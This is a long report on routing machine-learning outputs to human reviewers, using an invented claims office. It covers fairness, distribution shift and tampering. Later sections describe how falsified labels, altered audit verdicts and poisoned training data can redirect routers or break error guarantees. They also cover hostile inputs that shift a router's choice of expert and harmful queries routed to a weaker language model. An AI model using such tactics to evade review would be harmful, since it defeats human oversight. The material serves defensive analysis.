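Under the photo rule, every customer who sends a photo has to wait for a review, but their records are far more accurate than under the threshold. The rule does not help customers who send scans. If correcting a wrong record takes more than about ten times as long as a review, customers who send photos wait less on average under the photo rule. Otherwise, they wait less under the threshold.

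A threshold that ignores group membership can still send some groups to review more often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention can amplify existing disparities. But the pattern depends on the group. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict students' answers on the learning platform Eedi and abstain on about 20% of cases. Abstention rates were 19% to 22% for girls, boys and students of unspecified gender, but ranged from 15% to 18% for students in Years 5 to 8 and from 22% to 29% in Years 9 to 11. The study doesn't treat the age difference as unfair, because it reflects how hard the students' answers are to predict. A school that wanted equal rates could set a separate threshold for each year group.

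Equal abstention rates across large groups can hide unequal treatment of smaller ones. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers usually check abstention only for broad groups, even though confidence-based policies can disproportionately affect small subgroups.

Sending an input to a human reviewer also carries risks. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that clinicians missed significantly more positive cases when told the AI had abstained. If one group's cases go to reviewers more often, that group is also more exposed to such mistakes.

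An organisation could also misuse either approach. Rabanser and Papernot warn that institutions may cite a model's uncertainty to justify deferring people they would rather not serve. A provenance rule can serve the same purpose, but it names the source it delays, so customers or a regulator who see the rule can challenge it. Finding the same pattern under a confidence threshold requires counting reviews and errors for each group, which is possible only if the organisation records who belongs to it.

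## When the data change

The comparisons so far assumed that next week's documents would resemble the ones the office used to build its policy. A distribution shift is a change that breaks this assumption. Customers may buy new phones, a branch may replace its scanner, or the model's supplier may release an update. The same change can make one policy much worse without harming another, depending on the assumptions behind each.

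### What can change

Three changes matter for deferral:

- The mix of sources changes, while the model's error rate on each source stays the same.
- The model's error rate within a source changes.
- The link between confidence and correctness changes, so that the same score no longer means the same chance of error.

The photo rule depends on phone photos having the highest error rate and on clerks having time to read them all. A new mix of sources can leave clerks with more photos than they have time to read, and new error rates can make another source the worst. A change in what the score means doesn't affect the rule, because the rule doesn't use the score.

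A confidence threshold doesn't depend on which source is worst. If scans get harder to read and the model's scores on them fall, the threshold sends more scans to review without anyone adjusting it. But this assumes that documents with low scores are still the most likely to be wrong. All three changes can degrade a learned router that uses both the source and the score, as can changes in the reviewers, which Mou and colleagues studied.

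The table below applies four invented changes to the claims office, one at a time. Clerks still review 1,000 documents a week. If more than 1,000 have low confidence, the clerks pick 1,000 of those at random.

| Change | Total errors | Low-confidence documents | Errors caught by the photo rule | Errors caught by the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 590 | 1,000 | 250 | 300 |
| Photos rise by 2,000 a week and online forms fall by 2,000 | 1,050 | 1,486 | 250 | 396 |
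| Scans have 400 more errors, all with low confidence | 990 | 1,400 | 250 | 500 |
| 75 errors on photos move from low to high confidence, and 75 correct readings move the other way | 590 | 1,000 | 250 | 225 |
| Scans have 400 more errors, all with high confidence | 990 | 1,000 | 250 | 300 |

The threshold helps most when the new errors have low confidence scores. The photo rule does better than the threshold only when errors on photos have higher confidence scores than before.

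A new mix of sources can also invalidate a guarantee about the error rate above the confidence threshold. Suppose the office hires enough clerks to review all 1,486 low-confidence documents. The error rate on the documents it accepts without review still rises from 3.2% to 5.4%, although the model is no worse on any source. The rate rises because those documents now include a larger share of photos, and the model is wrong on 14% of the photos it is confident about, compared with 1.5% of the forms.

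*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the probability of each label, given the input, the same. In concept shift, that probability changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same. For a deferral policy, the label is whether the model is wrong, and the input is the information the policy uses. A fault in scanning software may therefore be covariate shift for a policy that uses the image, and concept shift for one that uses only the source and the score.

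The office can spot some of these changes without checking any answers. In the second row below the baseline, the extra low-confidence errors make the low-confidence pile grow. In the third row, errors move between high and low confidence but every count by source and score stays the same, so the counts don't reveal the change. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can meaningfully predict the labels in new data without some assumption about the kind of shift. The office therefore has to make such an assumption or check some new answers.

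### New scanning software

Suppose the office installs new scanning software that straightens pages slightly differently, and the model starts copying amounts from the wrong line. Its confidence stays high because the digits are sharp. Errors on scans rise from 200 to 600 a week, including a rise from 90 to 490 among the 1,700 scans on which the model is confident.

The photo rule still catches 250 errors and the threshold still catches 300, but their shares of all errors fall from 42% to 25% and from 51% to 30%, respectively. The best policy on familiar data, which ranks the six groups defined by source and confidence by their old error rates, catches 317 errors, or 32%.

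The clerks can't detect the problem from their own work. They see no scans under the photo rule, and under the threshold they see the same 300 low-confidence scans as before, with the same 110 errors. A manager who tracked only the errors found in review would conclude that nothing had changed.

An audit sample of scans would show the fault quickly. If clerks check 100 scans picked at random, they should find about 30 errors where the old rate predicts 10. The Wilson interval for 30 in 100 runs from 22% to 40%. About 85 of the scans would have high confidence, and with 24 errors among them the interval for confident scans would be 20% to 39%. Even the low end is above the 14% error rate on confident photos, so the office has good reason to change its order of review:

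| Group | Documents | Errors now | Error rate now | Reviewed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence photos | 300 | 150 | 50% | 300 | 150 |
| Low-confidence scans | 300 | 110 | 37% | 300 | 110 |
| Other scans | 1,700 | 490 | 29% | 400 | 115 |
| Other photos | 700 | 100 | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Low-confidence forms | 400 | 40 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Other forms | 6,600 | 100 | 1.5% | 0 | 0 |

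The new order catches about 375 errors with the same number of reviews. A sample of this size might wrongly put the other scans ahead of the low-confidence ones, but the office would still catch about 352. If the office chose what to review by source alone, it would switch from photos to scans and catch about 300.

More than 600 errors still get through because the clerks can't read all the bad scans. The audit is more useful for identifying the cause. Once the office knows that scans are the problem, it can go back to the old software.

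The audit works this well because it covers only scans. In a sample of 100 documents from the whole post, the change would raise the expected number of errors from six to about ten, but such a sample would contain ten or more errors about 7% of the time even if nothing had changed.

### When more abstention helps

The usual case for a threshold includes a promise that a stricter one will make the accepted answers more accurate. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives the exact condition for this. Let A(t) be the accuracy on inputs that score at least t, and let u be a stricter threshold than t. Then

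A(t) = w · A(u) + (1 − w) · B,

where w is the share of the inputs accepted at t that would also pass u, and B is the accuracy on the inputs in between. Moving from t to u raises accuracy or leaves it the same exactly when B is no higher than A(u). For stricter thresholds always to help, this must hold for every pair of thresholds. No band of scores may be more accurate than everything above it.

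Suppose 9,000 documents pass the office's threshold. The 1,000 with the highest scores are mostly sharp scans from the new software. The model is right on 75% of these and 95% of the other 8,000, so its accuracy on all 9,000 is 92.8%. If the office tries to be more cautious by accepting only the top 1,000, accuracy falls to 75%.

The theorem is simple, as Doku acknowledges, and is mainly useful as a check. An office can sort a labelled sample into bands by score and look for a band that does better than those above it. Predicting when such bands will appear is harder. Doku expects confidence scores to work when uncertainty comes from too little data, and to work less well when it comes from something the score doesn't measure, such as a change in people's tastes.

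To test this, Doku used MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. A model trained on the early ratings predicted later ones, abstaining on up to 25% of them, in steps of five percentage points. One confidence score was based on the number of training ratings for the user or the film, whichever was lower. Another was based on how much the predictions from an ensemble of five models differed. The table shows the root-mean-square error in stars, a measure of typical error that gives large errors extra weight.

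| Basis for abstaining | No abstention | 10% abstention | 25% abstention | Steps at which error rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 | 3 of 5 |
| Number of past ratings | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 | 3 of 5 |
| Predicted size of error | 1.027 | 1.022 | 1.016 | 1 of 5 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 | 1 of 5 |

The count helped at first by removing predictions with very little data behind them, but then it did harm, and at 25% abstention it was worse than abstaining at random. A long record of someone's ratings is little evidence of whether their taste has changed since. When Doku tested the model on users it had no ratings for, and used the number of ratings for each film as the score, error fell at every step, from 1.057 to 1.012.

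These effects are small. The best and worst methods differ by only 0.034 stars at 25% abstention, and the evidence that confidence fails over time comes mainly from this one dataset. But the ranking of the methods fits the explanation, and that ranking matters to an office choosing a score. A model's exposure to thousands of earlier scans is a poor reason to trust its reading of a scan made with new software.

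The same experiments also provide evidence about rules based on past errors. Doku marked the 5% of training predictions with the largest errors and trained a classifier to recognise them. Its AUROC was 0.711 on the training ratings and 0.624 on the later ones. The share of predictions with errors above that 5% cutoff rose to 14% on the later ratings.

Doku's conclusion that past exceptions are an unreliable guide under shift is stronger than its evidence supports. The fall was slightly larger on users and films held out from training, and Doku reports no test on fresh ratings from the same period, so some of the fall may come from comparing data the model had learned from with data it hadn't. An AUROC of 0.62 is also better than chance. In the table above, abstaining on the predictions with the largest predicted errors worked much better than counting past ratings, although it too relied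 on a model of past errors.

### Thirty months of Android apps

Software that detects malicious apps faces constant change because both harmful and harmless apps evolve. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro followed such detectors from July 2022 to December 2024 in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025). Their evaluation method, AURORA, covered 16 confidence functions, some of which scored the same classifier in different ways.

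The detectors were first trained on about 68,000 labelled apps from 2021. Each month they were updated with labels for 400 new apps, mostly the ones they were least certain about. A separate simulation sent uncertain apps to analysts. At the start of each month, the team reset the threshold for sending apps so that it would have sent an average of 400 a month over the previous six months. This required only the scores, not labels.

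An analyst who read the 400 most uncertain apps each month would have caught between 17.2% and 30.6% of the errors, depending on the confidence function. Picking apps at random would have caught 11.7%. Every confidence function therefore did better than random selection, but even the best missed more than two-thirds of the errors.

Some scores did worst on the inputs they rated safest. CADE, one of the detectors, measures how far an app is from the centre of the group it resembles and treats apps close to the centre as familiar. Among the 1% of apps that looked most familiar, its error rate was 16.8%, about twice the typical 8.1% for all apps. A rule that accepts apps below a distance threshold would accept these error-prone apps first.

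Abstention lowered the F1 score on accepted apps for nine of the 16 functions. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of malicious apps that the detector finds. It ignores harmless apps that the detector correctly clears, so a fall in F1 doesn't mean that the error rate rose. Suppose a detector accepts 1,000 apps, with 100 correct alarms, 50 false alarms and 50 missed threats. Its F1 is 67% and its error rate is 10%. If it abstains on 40 of the correct alarms, 10 of the false alarms and 10 of the missed threats, its F1 falls to 60% and its error rate falls to 8.5%.

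Abstaining could raise or lower F1 depending on the score used. For a detector called HCC, abstaining when the top-class probability was low cut F1 by 13.3 percentage points, while using a different score for the same predictions raised it by 4.1 points. However, the first score captured more of the errors, 27.4% against 17.2%. An office that wants to find the most errors could reasonably choose the first score, and one that wants to keep its correct alarms could choose the second.

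Herzog and colleagues also tracked how well each score separated errors from correct answers. Of the 16 scores, 13 got worse at this over time. The AUROC of HCC's second score fell from 0.62 in the first six months to 0.48 in the last six, slightly worse than chance.

The share of apps sent to analysts drifted too, despite the monthly reset. A threshold that met its target on the last six months can miss it afterward. The target was 11.7% of apps on average, but the actual shares ranged from 8.9% to 23.6%. Thirteen functions sent too few apps, and for 12 of them the shortfall grew over time. Three sent too many.

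Other results are more favourable to confidence scores. Abstention raised F1 by 6 to 7 points in all four configurations that used conformal scores, which compare each app with labelled examples of the class the detector assigned it to. Detection also declined much less, or not at all, on three older datasets. But a detector can improve while its confidence score gets worse. On one of those datasets, with 50 new labels a month, a detector's F1 rose by 1.81 points a month while the AUROC of its confidence score fell from 0.76 to 0.46.

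### Mixed sources and shared thresholds

A single confidence threshold can fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs arrive together. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from another collection. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on the SQuAD questions and 45% of the time on the others.

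They then trained a second model, called a calibrator, to predict when the first would be right. Its inputs were the five highest answer probabilities, the length of the answer and the length of the passage. Half its training examples came from SQuAD and half from a third collection, which represented outside data that a developer might have. The table shows how many questions each method could answer while staying 80% accurate, averaged over 20 pairs of outside collections.

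| Method | Questions answered at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own top probability | 48.2% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and known outside data | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% |

Known outside data helped even though it came from a different collection than the test questions, but it accounted for less than a third of the gain. It helped most when the two outside collections were similar. Passage length was also useful, partly because it differs between collections and so helps identify the source. Without passage length, coverage fell to 51.7%.

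A provenance rule would have done surprisingly well here. SQuAD questions made up half the test, and the model answered 81% of them correctly. A rule that accepted those answers and sent everything else to a person would have covered 50% of questions at 81% accuracy, slightly more than a rule based on the model's own probability. It couldn't have met a 90% accuracy target, but the calibrator could still answer 29% of questions at that level.

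Kamath and colleagues found that the model's own probability worked almost as well as the calibrator when all the questions came from one source, familiar or not. The probability did worse when sources were mixed, because its scores were not comparable across them. An office that records the source of each input could try setting a separate threshold for each source.

Newer scores can rank errors better on mixed data. Heng and Soh tested theirs on ImageNet photographs mixed with altered versions, such as sketches and corrupted pictures. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking of errors and 1 is about as good as random, the top-class probability averaged 0.387 and the margin 0.200. Combining the margin with a measure of how close each picture lay to past right and wrong answers gave 0.163. The margin also did as well on the mix with corrupted pictures (0.226) as on familiar photographs alone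 (0.246), so a shift in the data doesn't always make a confidence score worse.

### Moving a model to new rivers

In a study of salmon rivers, the review policy that worked best where it was developed failed almost completely elsewhere. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, used a model that takes weather and river flow and predicts whether the water is above 18°C, which is warm enough to harm salmon. They weighted a missed warm day 100 times as heavily as a review, and a false alarm three times as heavily.

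In later years at the original station, on the Columbia River, the model was right on 92.7% of days. Chow's rule, using the model's own confidence, had an average loss equivalent to 0.416 reviews a day. A learned estimate of the model's chance of error ranked errors slightly better, but its loss was higher, at 0.567, because it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for Chow's rule. A day predicted to be cool needed review if its chance of error was above 1%, and the team had only 1,195 past days for learning to estimate such small risks.

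The team then applied everything unchanged to ten other stations. The model was now wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days, depending on the station. Chow's rule sent only 8.2% to 35.6% of days to review and wasn't the cheapest policy at any station.

Yu and colleagues also included a check for unfamiliar inputs. It flagged any day whose measurements were further from the training data than those of 95% of the training days. At the new stations it flagged every day, so every day went to a reviewer, at a cost of one review a day. With a perfect reviewer, this policy had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, and a learned deferral router had the lowest cost at the other two.

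A provenance rule that sent every day's data from a new station to a person would have produced the same result without calculating any distances. Both the rule and the distance check depend on having enough reviewers. When the team required every policy to review exactly half the days, with reviewers who were right 95% of the time, the loss was 1.773 for the learned estimate and 1.778 for Chow's rule, compared with 1.865 for no review. The distance check correctly identified the data as unfamiliar, but it did not help in choosing which days to review first.

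The study is limited because it used simulated reviewers and illustrative costs, and because several of the new stations had no warm days in the season studied. Even at the original station, a simple model that used only the month was right 94.1% of the time, more often than the main model. The check would also miss a shift that changed the right answers without changing the measurements.

### Recalibration and fresh labels

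Recalibration is the usual remedy for shift, and it helped a lot in one breast screening study. *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance* (2023) reports that a software upgrade on the X-ray equipment roughly tripled the share of women whom an AI system would have recalled for further tests. Adjusting the threshold lowered that share from 47.7% to 13.0%, according to the study's accepted manuscript. With a separate threshold for each software version, the system would still have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancers the screening service had found.

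That upgrade was easier to notice than the claims office's scanner fault, because the tripling of recalls could be seen without any labels. Other studies suggest that such adjustments are normal for these systems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that Google's mammography system needed a new threshold when 12 British sites tried it on current patients. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, setting a separate threshold for each device cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. But the AI alone still did worse than the existing process, in which two people read each image and a panel discusses doubtful cases.

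A new threshold changes how many inputs go to review, but not their order. Doku updated the thresholds on the MovieLens data after every 5,000 ratings. At 15% abstention, the average error was 1.032, slightly worse than 1.028 with fixed thresholds. No threshold on the count of past ratings could show whose taste had changed.

This agrees with Rabanser and Papernot's finding that rescaling scores rarely improves their ranking, but that finding applies to a single rescaling applied to all inputs. If the claims office recalibrates scans separately, it can learn that a confident scan now has a 29% chance of error and move it ahead of a confident photo. That is the same change as re-ranking the six groups. It requires a record of each document's source and checked answers from the new scans.

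With more checked answers, the office can safely accept more of the model's answers without review. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) set thresholds for an image classifier with a statistical guarantee that no more than 5% of accepted answers would be wrong. The best score accepted 71% of new images with 250 labelled images and 85% with 1,000, so the smaller set required about twice as much human review for the same guarantee. The test used no shifted data. Like the guarantees described earlier, this one no longer holds when the data change, and the office then needs new labels to restore it.

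When a fault is large, those labels cost much less than they save. If two clerks read each of 100 scans, the audit takes 200 reviews, or £800 at £4 each, plus a little for settling disagreements. Re-ranking then catches about 75 more errors a week than the old threshold, which saves £15,000 at £200 an error. Smaller faults are harder to find. If the error rate on scans rose from 10% to 15%, an audit of 100 would typically find 15 errors. The interval would run from 9% to 23%, which includes the old rate, so the office couldn't be sure that anything had changed.

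If the office audits scans once every 13 weeks, a fault that starts at a random moment lasts six and a half weeks on average before the next audit. In that time the office accepts about 490 errors that re-ranking would have caught. It could shorten the delay by auditing scans whenever the scanning software changes, if someone records the software version.

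## Falsified labels and hostile inputs

A scanner fault changes the claims office's documents by accident, but some people have a reason to mislead the office. A customer who learns that every phone photo waits for a clerk may label a photo as a scan. A supplier whose fee depends on the model's accuracy gains if errors go unrecorded. Relabelling means deliberately changing a label, either an input's metadata or the record of whether the model was right.

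False metadata misroutes one document, whereas false verdicts distort the policy and so affect every document it sorts afterwards, including those from honest customers.

### Photos that arrive labelled as scans

Suppose half the phone photos arrive labelled as scans, and the mislabelling is unrelated to the model's confidence. The photo rule now sends clerks only 500 photos, so it catches 125 errors instead of 250. Clerks could spend the half of their time this frees on randomly picked documents labelled as scans, and would catch about 65 more errors. The confidence threshold still catches 300 errors because it doesn't use the label.

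The policy that ranks six groups by source and confidence does use the label, but it loses almost nothing:

| Group, going by the label | Documents | Errors | Reviewed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence photos | 150 | 75 | 150 | 75 |
| Low-confidence scans | 450 | 185 | 450 | 185 |
| Other photos | 350 | 50 | 350 | 50 |
| Low-confidence forms | 400 | 40 | 50 | 5 |
| Other scans | 2,050 | 140 | 0 | 0 |
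| Other forms | 6,600 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Clerks catch 315 errors in total, compared with about 317 when every label is true. The false labels move 150 low-confidence photos into the group of low-confidence scans, but clerks read both groups in full. The label matters only for high-confidence photos. With true labels, clerks read 400 of these, but now they can find only 350. Their last 50 reviews go to low-confidence forms, where the error rate is 10% instead of 14%, so they catch about two fewer errors.

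Other patterns of mislabelling do more damage. In the last row of the next table, a fault in the office's app labels 1,000 online forms as photos. The photo rule then flags 2,000 documents, and clerks read a random half of them.

| What happens to the labels | Photo rule | Confidence threshold | Ranking six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are true | 250 | 300 | 317 |
| Half the photos arrive as scans | 125 | 300 | 315 |
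| All the photos arrive as scans | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 1,000 forms arrive as photos | 135 | 300 | 290 |

In the last row, the ranking does worse than the threshold because clerks spend time on high-confidence forms that the records list as photos. Re-estimating the error rates would bring the ranking back to 300.

An audit sample can reveal false labels if clerks record what each document really is. If half the photos carry the wrong label, clerks should find about 20 photos among 100 documents labelled as scans. If they recorded only the model's mistakes, they would find about 13 instead of the 10 predicted by the old error rate, and that difference could easily be chance.

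### Who controls the label

How far an office can trust metadata depends on who could have changed it.

| Grade | Examples | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared by the sender | File name, a box ticked "scan", the date stored in a photo | The sender |
| Observed by the receiver | Upload channel, arrival time, the number of the office's own scanner | Someone with access to the office's systems |
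| Cryptographically signed | A camera's signed record of when it took a photo | Someone who controls the signing device or its key |

The photo rule relies on the weakest grade if the office takes the customer's word for the source. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends routing on validated metadata that the application controls, such as a customer's account tier. But observed metadata can be accurate and still not useful. For example, the office can be certain that a document came through its upload page, but this doesn't distinguish photos from scans because customers upload both there.

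Under the photo rule, a document with no label escapes review. The rules for eye-screening software instead allow a clinic to use only images from named cameras, so an image of unknown origin doesn't qualify. Leaving the label off therefore gains nothing, though someone could still falsely name an approved camera.

### Inferring the label from the content

An office can also work out a label itself from the content. Google does this with Magika, which identifies a file's type from its bytes, ignoring its name. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Magika*, explain that file extensions and similar markers can be lost when a file is copied or forged by the sender. They trained Magika's small neural network on 24 million files of 113 types. On 1.2 million test files, its average F1 score, the measure used earlier for the Android malware detectors, was 99%. The best of four existing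 tools scored 88%, even counting only the types it supported.

Gmail uses Magika's labels to send each attachment to the malware scanner for its file type, because its specialised scanners are too resource-intensive to run on everything. The system handles hundreds of billions of files a week. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that Magika sends several million files a day to the scanners for Microsoft Office documents that those scanners would otherwise have missed. According to Google figures quoted in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), Magika increased the number of files reaching specialised scanners for malicious documents by 11% and left only 3% of files unidentified.

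Magika also has a confidence threshold for each file type, set so that about 99% of the files it gives that label are of that type. A file that scores below the threshold gets a generic label, such as "unknown". The program can therefore abstain from labelling a file, as a deferral policy can abstain from accepting an answer. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) describes a version that supports more than 200 types, and the project's page, *Magika*, reports average precision and recall of about 99%.

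These accuracy figures are a poor guide to performance on deceptive files. For the 2024 test, the team excluded files from one of its two sources if any antivirus program flagged them as malicious, because such files are more likely to disguise their type. Almost every type also had the same number of test files, so accuracy would be lower for a mailbox full of a harder type, such as plain text, which scored only 84%. Nasr and colleagues later found that a sender could mislead the routing, and Google now runs a hardened version in Gmail.

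Magika wouldn't solve the claims office's problem, because a photo that a phone app has saved as a PDF really is a PDF. The office would need a classifier that recognises photographed pages. Suppose it recognises 95% of photos, whatever their label, and misclassifies 1% of scans, but no forms, as photos. A photo rule based on this classifier would send clerks 970 documents and catch about 240 errors.

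### What a signature proves

A digital signature ties a record to a file, so anyone who checks should be able to detect a later change to either. The leading standard for media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A camera or editing program can use the standard to attach a signed record of how, when and where it made a file.

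Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, assess signed provenance records for Microsoft, which helped found C2PA. They contrast these records with ordinary photo metadata, which is unsigned and easy to edit. A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since someone signed it, but not that the signer's claims were true.

The Microsoft team also considered combining signed records with hidden watermarks and with fingerprints, which are summaries of the content that a checker can look up in a database. They listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get. Only 20 justified high confidence, and all 20 required a valid signed record, either attached to the file or recovered through its watermark.

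High confidence also requires secure signing. A well-run data centre can provide it, but a conventional camera working offline can't. Personal computers are especially hard to secure because their owners can change any program on them. Phones are easier because Android and iOS can detect some kinds of tampering and protect the signing software. That is encouraging for an office that receives phone photos, but the strength of the evidence still depends on the phone.

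Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that the C2PA specifications meet neither of their own security goals, which are to reveal tampering with the signed record and with the protected parts of the file. They also find that the standard fails to meet three other goals they consider essential: reliable timestamps, consistent results from different checkers, and protection of the whole file.

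Some of the faults would matter to an insurer. Checkers aren't required to find out whether a signing certificate has been withdrawn. Months after Nikon withdrew one camera's certificate, one approved checker reported a signature made with that camera as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the withdrawal. Signatures can also expire before a long claim ends. An image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

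Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence. Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, adopted none.

Most photos have no signed record. C2PA acknowledges that its design doesn't protect against someone removing the whole record. *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British partners, still advises against automatically trusting a file less because it has no record. The creator may want privacy, or the device may not support signing. A claims office that reviewed every unsigned photo would therefore mostly be checking honest customers, although at a 25% error rate it has reason to review them anyway.

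*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats the origin of a file without a record as unresolved. A conflict between signals is more informative than a missing record because it gives a reviewer something specific to investigate. The claims office could use such conflicts without any signatures, by sending clerks every document that is labelled as a scan but classified as a photo. If half the photos arrived labelled as scans, clerks would review 495 of these conflicting documents, containing about 121 errors, in addition to the 500 photos with true labels. They would catch about 246 errors in total, nearly as many as when every label was true.

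### Falsified verdicts

A provenance rule also depends on the record of past errors. Suppose the office reviews any source with an error rate above 10%, and an audit of 200 phone photos finds 50 errors, a rate of 25%. If someone changes 30 of those verdicts from wrong to right, the record shows 20 errors in 200, or exactly 10%. Clerks then stop reviewing phone photos, and the office accepts 250 errors a week that they used to see.

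Confidence intervals don't protect against altered verdicts, because the calculation assumes that every verdict is honest. The Wilson interval is 19% to 31% for the true count and 7% to 15% for the altered count. Someone who saw only the altered figures would conclude that photos were probably about as reliable as scans.

Rechecking a few verdicts works better. The altered record marks 180 photos as right, and 30 of those marks are false. If a clerk who had no part in the audit rereads 20 of the 180, picked at random, the clerk has a 98% chance of finding at least one false mark and will find more than three on average. At £4 a review, this costs £80.

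The office can also decide in advance how many false verdicts its rule should withstand. To allow for ten, it adds ten to each source's error count before comparing the error rate with 10%. A source with 200 audited documents then goes unreviewed only if it has ten or fewer recorded errors, so the office will also review some sources whose true error rate is between 5% and 10%. To allow for 30 false verdicts with the same sample, it would have to review every source, because 30 in 200 is 15%. With 1,000 audited documents, 30 false verdicts would shift the rate by only three percentage points.

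False verdicts affect a confidence threshold only if the office uses verdicts to set it. The office doesn't need verdicts to send clerks the 1,000 documents with the lowest scores, but it does need them to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. In the earlier example, the office found 29 errors among 900 accepted documents and could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 4.4%. If someone hides ten of those errors, the calculated limit falls to 3.1%, which is below the threshold's actual error rate of 3.2%.

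*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) reports a similar weakness in conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers designed to include the right one at a chosen rate. Random mistakes in the calibration labels mostly do no harm, but a few deliberately chosen changes can break the guarantee. Allowing for a few such changes in advance makes the sets barely larger.

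*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) sets the standard that tampering within a stated limit should neither remove an answer from an individual input's set nor add one. If an office reviews every document with more than one answer in its set, removing an answer could let a doubtful document through, and adding one could waste a clerk's time.

### False verdicts in a learned router

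Policies that use more detail can suffer more from false verdicts. Suppose the office ranks its six groups using the same audit of 200 photos, and the audit matches the true rates, with 30 errors in 60 low-confidence photos and 20 in the other 140. If the 30 false verdicts are spread evenly over the errors, the office reviews only the low-confidence documents and catches 300 errors a week. If they all fall on low-confidence photos, that group appears to have no errors, so the clerks read the low-confidence scans and the other photos instead and catch 210. With honest data, the photo rule and the confidence threshold would each catch more than that.

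A learned router that uses the source and the score can make the same mistake, and the office may not notice that low-confidence photos no longer go to review. Retraining may not correct it, because clerks no longer give verdicts on those photos. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* warns that someone who can influence the results a router retrains on could deliberately bias it.

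There is little direct evidence of such tampering. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) looked at routers that choose between a strong and a weak language model. Of 48 harmful queries that went to the weak model, 45 closely resembled examples in the training data. This suggests that the router was repeating patterns in that data, and that false examples could redirect similar queries. However, the link was weak for other kinds of query, and the comparison doesn't show that anyone had altered the data.

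### Content that misleads the score

A sender can sometimes shape an input so that a model gets it wrong with high confidence. Suppose senders do this to 100 of the low-confidence photos that the claims model misreads, raising their scores above the threshold. The threshold then catches about 200 errors instead of 300. The photo rule still catches 250, and the ranking of six groups catches 285 because it also sends clerks many of the high-confidence photos.

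*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies the equivalent problem for a router that chooses between a fixed model and several experts. A hostile input might make the router send a case to any option except the best one, or to one particular expert, perhaps because that expert earns a fee per case.

Their defence, called SARD, trains the router to make the same choice when an input changes slightly. The ideal objective would be the worst loss that any permitted change could cause, but minimising it exactly is computationally infeasible. SARD replaces it with a smooth surrogate. Leaving out a scaling constant, the loss on each training case is the sum, over every option j, of

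τⱼ · [Φ(x, j) + ν · max ‖Δ(x′, j) − Δ(x, j)‖].

Φ is an ordinary training loss that falls as the router favours option j. The weight τⱼ is the total cost of the other options, so the router learns to choose j when the others would do badly. Δ(x, j) lists the gaps between the router's score for j and its scores for the other options. The maximum covers every altered input x′ within a set distance of the original, and ν sets the penalty's weight. An altered input can redirect a case only by changing which option scores highest. The penalty makes this harder by keeping the gaps steady.

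Montreuil and colleagues prove that the approach is consistent. Under certain assumptions, the excess worst-case deferral loss is at most the model's own excess loss plus a constant times the router's excess surrogate loss. The guarantee covers only changes up to the chosen size, and it doesn't ensure that the router will handle a particular input correctly.

The tests of SARD used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the prediction of Californian house prices. Each test had three experts, one weaker than the others. House-price errors are root-mean-square errors.

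| Test | Router | Normal inputs | Attack on the choice of expert | Attack that favours the weak expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, accuracy | Standard | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| Photographs, accuracy | SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |
| House prices, error | Standard | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| House prices, error | SARD | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The protection did not reduce normal accuracy on house prices, but it lowered it by 5.8 percentage points on photographs. Based on the first kind of attack, SARD would make fewer mistakes overall only if more than 15% of inputs were hostile. If a mistake on a hostile input were ten times as harmful as any other, SARD would be worthwhile once more than about 2% of inputs were hostile. An office would need some idea of how often people try to deceive it before adopting this protection.

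The defence protects only the router. Montreuil and colleagues assume that the model and the experts give the same answers to an altered input as to the original, and leave the office to protect both separately. SARD also does not protect against false verdicts in its own training data.

### Prompt injection

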